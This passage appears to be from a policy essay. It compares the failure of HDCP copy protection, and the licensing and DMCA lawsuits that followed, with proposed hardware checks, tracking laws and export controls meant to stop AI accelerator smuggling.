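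A controller can check some readings by repeating part of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the calculations of one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU. It could choose calculations at random and compare the results, and check that power use and network traffic fit the owner's description. To deceive the controller, the owner would have to make all the false readings agree.

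The objection is therefore correct, but authentication is still useful because without it the owner can replace the controller with a fake and doesn't need to falsify any readings. The objection does mean that vendors should not spend heavily on authentication while the readings remain easy to falsify. If $200 of extra wiring can deceive a sensor, an attacker has no reason to spend $2,100 on defeating pairing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that checks on AI development are only as robust as their weakest part.

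### Large clusters are harder to hide

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale AI development as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. Unlike a video recorder, which fits in a cupboard, these chips need a building, a large electricity supply, cooling and staff. Defenders of hardware limits can therefore reply that controllers only need to make large attacks expensive or likely to be discovered, not stop every attack.

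Large-scale forgery is easier to catch with random inspections. Suppose a company attaches forged controllers to 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. If inspectors examine 50 accelerators chosen at random, the probability that they miss every forgery is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If they recognise only half of the forgeries they examine, the probability rises to about 8%. HDCP's licensor could not inspect people's homes, and finding one recorder would not have removed its copies from the internet.

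For states, Ansari recommends a standard like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari also argues that even governments could not afford to probe or edit thousands of chips individually. This argument is convincing for attacks that require opening a chip and altering its circuits, but less convincing for cheaper methods. At the 15 minutes reported for the TEE.fail attack, one set-up running continuously could process 10,000 similar devices in about 104 days, and ten could do it in about 10 days.

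Petrie and Aarne make a similar case for imperfect security, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder without perfect verification. It is a poor example because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

The argument for partial security is most persuasive when applied to a company that operates known data centres under its own country's laws. Such a company has a lot to lose, and an attack on thousands of accelerators would involve many employees, any of whom might report it. Petrie and Aarne expect it to tamper with only a few devices, which it could report as lost if inspectors asked for them. The argument fails for a government that has decided to break an agreement openly, because it no longer cares what inspectors find and can assign thousands of specialists to defeating the security.

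Inspectors also have to know where the accelerators are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that developers might hide data centres or disperse them, and that finding one doesn't reveal what it is used for. Power consumption can expose a large site, but Ansari found no published study of how often this method would mistake other heavy computing for AI training. Dispersed training makes detection harder still. In INTELLECT-1, a project that Ansari cites, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so a developer could divide the work among smaller sites that attract less attention.

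## Licences, lawsuits and export law when the keys fail

From September 2010, anyone could compute working HDCP 1 device keys for free, but manufacturers kept paying for them. Five years later the licensor had more than 550 licensees, according to Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015), which opened a lawsuit over converter boxes. By then the system depended more on contracts and copyright law than on the secrecy of the master key.

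### Why manufacturers kept paying

In 2001 a manufacturer could license 10,000 device key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each, as Crosby and colleagues reported. They saw the low price as a security problem because it meant that the licensor "sells a large portion of its master secret to every HDCP licensee". At that rate, the about 42 pairs needed to work out the master key come to about $67. Only the licence contract prevented a manufacturer from calculating the master key.

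Fixed costs were a heavier burden, at least for small companies. A developer who commented anonymously on the 2010 post by Princeton CITP put an HDMI licence at $15,000, the HDCP keys at another $15,000 and compliance testing at $100,000. If this one person's figures are right, the $130,000 total comes to 13 cents per unit for a company that makes a million televisions, but $130 per unit for one that makes a thousand specialist boxes.

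Film studios gave manufacturers a stronger reason to pay for an HDCP licence. Warner Bros. told the court that it required HDCP in many of its own licences for pay-per-view and video on demand. A player without HDCP could not offer those films, and a television without HDCP would get no picture from the player. Manufacturers also needed an HDCP licence to get HDCP 2 keys, because nobody can compute those keys from the published table.

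Edward Felten thought this arrangement was the real point of HDCP, which he saw mainly as a tool for shaping the electronics market. He thought manufacturers might take "a few more liberties" after the leak to make things work for their customers. For those customers, HDCP's main practical effect had been to add one more way for their equipment to fail.

Felten stated the market argument in one sentence without developing it, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The licence restricted what a product could do, which is why overlay boxes like NeTV were so hard to make under one. Manufacturers first had to take the licence because the keys were secret. After the keys became public, they still had to take it because of the studios' requirements and the threat of lawsuits.

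Later events mostly support Felten, since the licensor kept its customers and raised its fees in 2024. But the licensor also replaced the cryptography, fixed the flaws in version 2.1 and tightened the rules for protecting keys, which it would hardly have needed to do if it cared only about its hold on the market.

### A broken lock is still a lock in law

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans making, importing or selling a device that circumvents copy protection. A device falls under the ban if it meets any one of three tests:

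- Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has only limited commercial use apart from circumvention.
- The seller knowingly markets it for circumvention.

The ban covers only protection that "effectively" controls access to a work. By law, protection is effective if, in normal operation, people need to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get at the work. This definition doesn't depend on how hard the protection is to break, so a system can meet it even if its master key is on Pastebin. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. relied on this definition. They also told the court that only compliant devices held the secret device keys, which had been untrue of HDCP 1 for five years.

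A seller who breaks this law owes either the copyright owner's losses plus the seller's own profits, or $200 to $2,500 per device. A television maker that computed its own HDCP 1 keys would save $1.60 per set but risk up to $2,500 in damages on each one. Another commenter on Felten's post argued that selling an unlicensed player might be safer, because a player encrypts the video for the cable and doesn't circumvent anything.

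bunnie designed NeTV with the same law in mind. The box used the master key to draw over a film without decrypting it, which gave the key a commercial use other than copying. It's a clever argument, but not a safe one. The law's definition of circumvention goes beyond decryption and also covers avoiding or impairing the protection, and a court might well put NeTV's calculation of the session secret under one of those words.

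The legal test is whether the copyright owner has authorised the decryption. A commenter, John Millington, pointed out that this is different from having permission from the inventor of the protection. Someone who strips HDCP from their own holiday video, for example, has the copyright owner's permission. The complaint, however, alleged that the defendant decrypted without the authority of the "plaintiffs", who included the licensor.

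### LegendSky and Ace Deal

Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, the Chinese company that sold converter boxes under the HDfury name, in New York on 31 December 2015. The suit covered 14 products, and only one of them, the Integral, handled HDCP 2.2. LegendSky's website listed versions of HDCP 1 for six others and no version for the remaining seven, so most of the products could defeat at most HDCP 1, which had already been publicly broken.

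The two companies said they had tested three of the products, including the Integral, and found that each passed on the video unencrypted. They also quoted LegendSky's website, where the company conceded that a box that removes HDCP for an unsupported monitor is illegal under the DMCA. The suit also included a false advertising claim that LegendSky had pretended to have the licensor's approval.

LegendSky replied that its boxes converted HDCP to an older version, such as 1.4, rather than stripping it. According to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*, the company argued that the DMCA allows such conversion for interoperability and that the licensor's own agreement permits it. It named Netflix, Disney, NBC and CBS among its customers. It also countersued for defamation and monopolisation, calling the lawsuit a "bludgeon" to protect the licensor's fees.

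The two sides disagreed about whether the boxes encrypted their output. They reached a confidential agreement in 2016, so LegendSky's argument was never tested in court. Conversion to HDCP 1.4 offers little technical protection anyway.

In a second case, by contrast, Ace Deal, a small hardware seller in California, admitted violating the DMCA and agreed to pay $5,250,000, according to TorrentFreak's *4K Content Protection “Stripper” Must Pay $5 Million in Damages*. It had sold 2,078 devices, so the settlement came to about $2,526 per device, almost exactly the legal maximum. Ace Deal also accepted a permanent ban on selling such products. Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* attributed the different outcome to Ace Deal not having the defence that LegendSky had. Ace Deal's location may have mattered as much, because a Californian shop can't easily ignore an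 American court.

The Ace Deal settlement would frighten any American shop thinking of selling the same boxes, even if the company never paid in full, which TorrentFreak thought possible. LegendSky was harder to deter, and had kept selling after the licensor demanded that it stop. But about two years after the lawsuit, HDfury was advertising the Integral as fully compliant and itself as an official HDCP member. The licensor's test centre had helped it qualify. The licensor got a former opponent to follow its rules, which is the kind of success we would expect from Felten's argument.

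We can learn little from either case about people who never sell anything. Someone who built an interceptor at home from a published design had little to fear, because the licensor would never hear of it. The clearest example of deterrence in HDCP's history is still Niels Ferguson's silence about the flaw in 2001. A law that silences researchers deprives the public of warnings, so a similar ban for AI chips would need an exception for people who test the chips.

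### Whether law could back up a check between chips

The DMCA would probably be little help against forged controllers, because it protects copyrighted works and an accelerator's owner wants computation. In a similar case in 2004, *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a US appeals court considered chips that let other companies' toner cartridges pass a printer's authentication check. The court lifted an order against the chips' maker, reasoning that the check did not control access to the printer's software in the sense the law requires, because anyone who owned the printer could read it. The DMCA might apply if the firmware were encrypted, but a government that wanted to ban forged controllers would do better to write a law against them.

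Export law is the more natural tool, and its penalties are far heavier than the DMCA's. Violators can face up to 20 years in prison and civil fines of twice the transaction's value.

The sums at stake are larger too. AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026) puts a single smuggling case at $2.5 billion, nearly 500 times the Ace Deal settlement. Damages of $2,500 per device would add only about 8% to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator. Even the heavier fine may not deter smugglers. Suppose a smuggler resells accelerators at a 50% markup and, if caught, loses the profit and pays twice what the chips cost. Smuggling is then profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 20%.

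A hardware check could help enforce export law even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. A chip that reports its location, or stops working without a fresh licence, makes smuggling more likely to be discovered. The check needs to raise a smuggler's chance of being caught from, say, 10% to 30%, which is much easier than stopping every attack.

Chip smugglers are less visible than the sellers in the HDCP cases. Ace Deal had a shop window, and LegendSky had a website that let the plaintiffs argue for a New York court's jurisdiction. Smuggling networks work through intermediaries and have strong reasons to stay hidden. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is an example of how slowly a case can move. US investigators began examining it in 2024 on suspicion of routing Nvidia chips to China, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice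 Department* (2026) by Public Trust Tracker, a website that follows such allegations. As of 1 December 2026, no charges or court filings were public. The US government had blacklisted the company only the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

Jurisdiction ends when the owner is a foreign state or a company under its protection. The US claims that its export law follows a chip through every later sale, but someone has to enforce that law where the chip is, and China is unlikely to do so. Beijing has denounced the new American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

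Blacklisting deters a company only if it wants to keep buying. HDCP's licensor could offer LegendSky membership, which was valuable. A Chinese company that already can't buy the best accelerators legally has no comparable benefit to lose. Tighter export bans therefore weaken the kind of threat that made HDCP's licences effective.

The vendor's interests differ as well. Each converter box sold threatened the licensor's income, which gave it a direct reason to sue, whereas a chipmaker has already been paid for an accelerator that someone later smuggles. Nvidia denies any wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a statement prepared for a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that the company had not knowingly sold to firms that diverted chips to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). At the hearing he conceded that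 smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Even if Nvidia is honest, it has less to gain from catching smugglers than HDCP's licensor had from stopping Ace Deal, though a legal duty on the vendor could change that.

### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act would create such a duty. In December 2026 congressional leaders were attaching it to the annual defence bill, together with two other export-control measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes all three:

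| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment |

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a good chance of becoming law.

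The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. It would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The text would also cap total shipments of covered chips to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The RIA Novosti report does not mention the Chip Security Act. As of 9 December, the defence bill was not yet law.

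Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will not lead to accelerators that check their controllers. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The department must choose techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. That wording favours location checks and audits over techniques still being researched.

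Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence or borrow enough accelerators to make up the count. Random or short-notice visits would be an easy improvement, and the Commerce Department could apparently order them without a change in the law.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia has opposed any feature that would let an outsider disable its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. Reber argued that a built-in weakness would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government chip for encrypted telephones, which gave the authorities a way to listen in. Researchers found flaws in it, and it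 failed.

The argument about hackers is strong against a chip that obeys a remote shutdown command, because anyone who steals the command key can switch off other people's data centres. It is weaker against licences that expire, because a thief with the licensing key could issue licences but not cancel those already in use. Revocation lists fall in between, since someone who could sign a false list might disable thousands of genuine controllers.

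The argument about trust is harder to answer because a foreign customer would depend on American authorities even if no hacker ever obtained the keys.

Neither argument applies strongly to the Chip Security Act, which requires no off-switch. Nvidia's trade association still opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

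Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account more plausible. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that specialist GPU cloud providers outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits.

This is close to HDCP's licensing model. Providers accept the vendor's conditions because they want more chips, and the vendor can stop selling to providers that refuse. Smugglers presumably won't install the software, but the vendor can at least ask a customer why 5,000 of the accelerators it bought have never reported. A dishonest customer may then try to make the software report accelerators that are no longer there, so Nvidia would still need the chips to prove their identity.

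### Rohlf, Heim and their critics

Rohlf's 2024 comparison of hardware governance with digital rights management was mainly technical. Rohlf expects a state to extract a chip's firmware and search it for flaws, and to target the source code and the engineers' computers. The vendor would then struggle to patch the chip, because the adversary has it. Rohlf concludes that a mechanism must be "near perfect" to have lasting value.

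The iPhone's security processor, which CNAS cites in its proposal, is a counterexample because it has largely held up. Rohlf replies that a state has far more to gain from defeating export controls than anyone has from unlocking a phone, and will spend accordingly. That is fair, but a government that values the controls that highly can also afford to spend much more on the chip's security.

Rohlf's comparison leaves out why copy protection like HDCP survived its technical failures. Most manufacturers were honest companies that wanted licences, and the studios could live with some piracy. Export controls, however, target buyers who don't want a licence or can't get one. A check that restrains only honest data centres would fail to stop smuggling, though it might still be useful for domestic regulation or for an agreement between two states that both want to keep it.

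Lennart Heim, who helped write RAND's proposal, has also urged caution. Heim's *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) argues that these mechanisms govern chips, and only indirectly AI. If better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, a limit on chips restrains them less. New hardware also takes years to reach most data centres, and determined attackers may still defeat it. Rohlf goes further. He doubts that computing power is a good measure of danger at all, and says the evidence that larger models are less safe is largely assumed.

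Supporters of the mechanisms accept much of this. Petrie and Aarne also expect built-in hardware to spread slowly, which is one reason they consider add-on controllers. Open-source designs might reassure customers who fear a backdoor. But supporters don't think the mechanisms need to be nearly perfect, because a design that lost a few hundred chips could still meet Petrie's goal of preventing large-scale misuse.

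They have no comparable answer to better algorithms, because no change to a chip can stop developers from using it more efficiently. A regulator could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under the rules and give more chip owners a reason to try to evade them.
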